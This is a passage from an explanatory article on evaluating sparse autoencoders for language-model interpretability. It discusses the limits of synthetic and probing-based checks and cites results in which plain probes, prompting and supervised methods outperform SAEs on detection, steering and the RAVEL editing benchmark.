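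Chanin could not check this because synthetic features have only a direction and a frequency, with no text for an explainer to read. Researchers could name each feature and show the explainer lists of the active names, but this would remove most of the difficulty of the real task. RAVEL can't be checked on synthetic vectors either, because it needs a real language model to edit.

Agreement with probing would not establish that the interpretability score tracks true quality. Suppose probing correlates at 0.7 with true quality and the interpretability score correlates at 0.5 with probing. By the formula given earlier for two methods that both correlate with human ratings, the correlation between the interpretability score and true quality could then be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97.

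### SAE probes and plain probes

Every comparison so far is among SAEs, but the best SAE can still be worse than a method that doesn't use one. According to Chanin's summary, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that probes on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression, an ordinary classifier that needs no SAE. The comparison covered scarce data, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. SAEBench's sae-probes metric grew out of this work, so the SAE that scores highest on it can still do worse than logistic regression.

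Karvonen and colleagues report that every SAE clearly beat the 0.65 accuracy of probes on single raw coordinates of the activation vector. This fairly tests whether latents are better units than coordinates, but a user who only wants to detect a concept can give a classifier the whole vector, so that classifier is the more relevant baseline for detection.

SAEs also scored lower than other methods on steering and editing. Chanin cites AxBench as finding that steering with SAEs works less well than prompting, or than adding the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. On the editing benchmark RAVEL, a supervised method trained by Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87, while the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents averaged 0.706 in Chanin's runs. A plain probe needs labelled examples, so it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. An SAE might,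 but accuracy on labelled concepts doesn't test whether it can.
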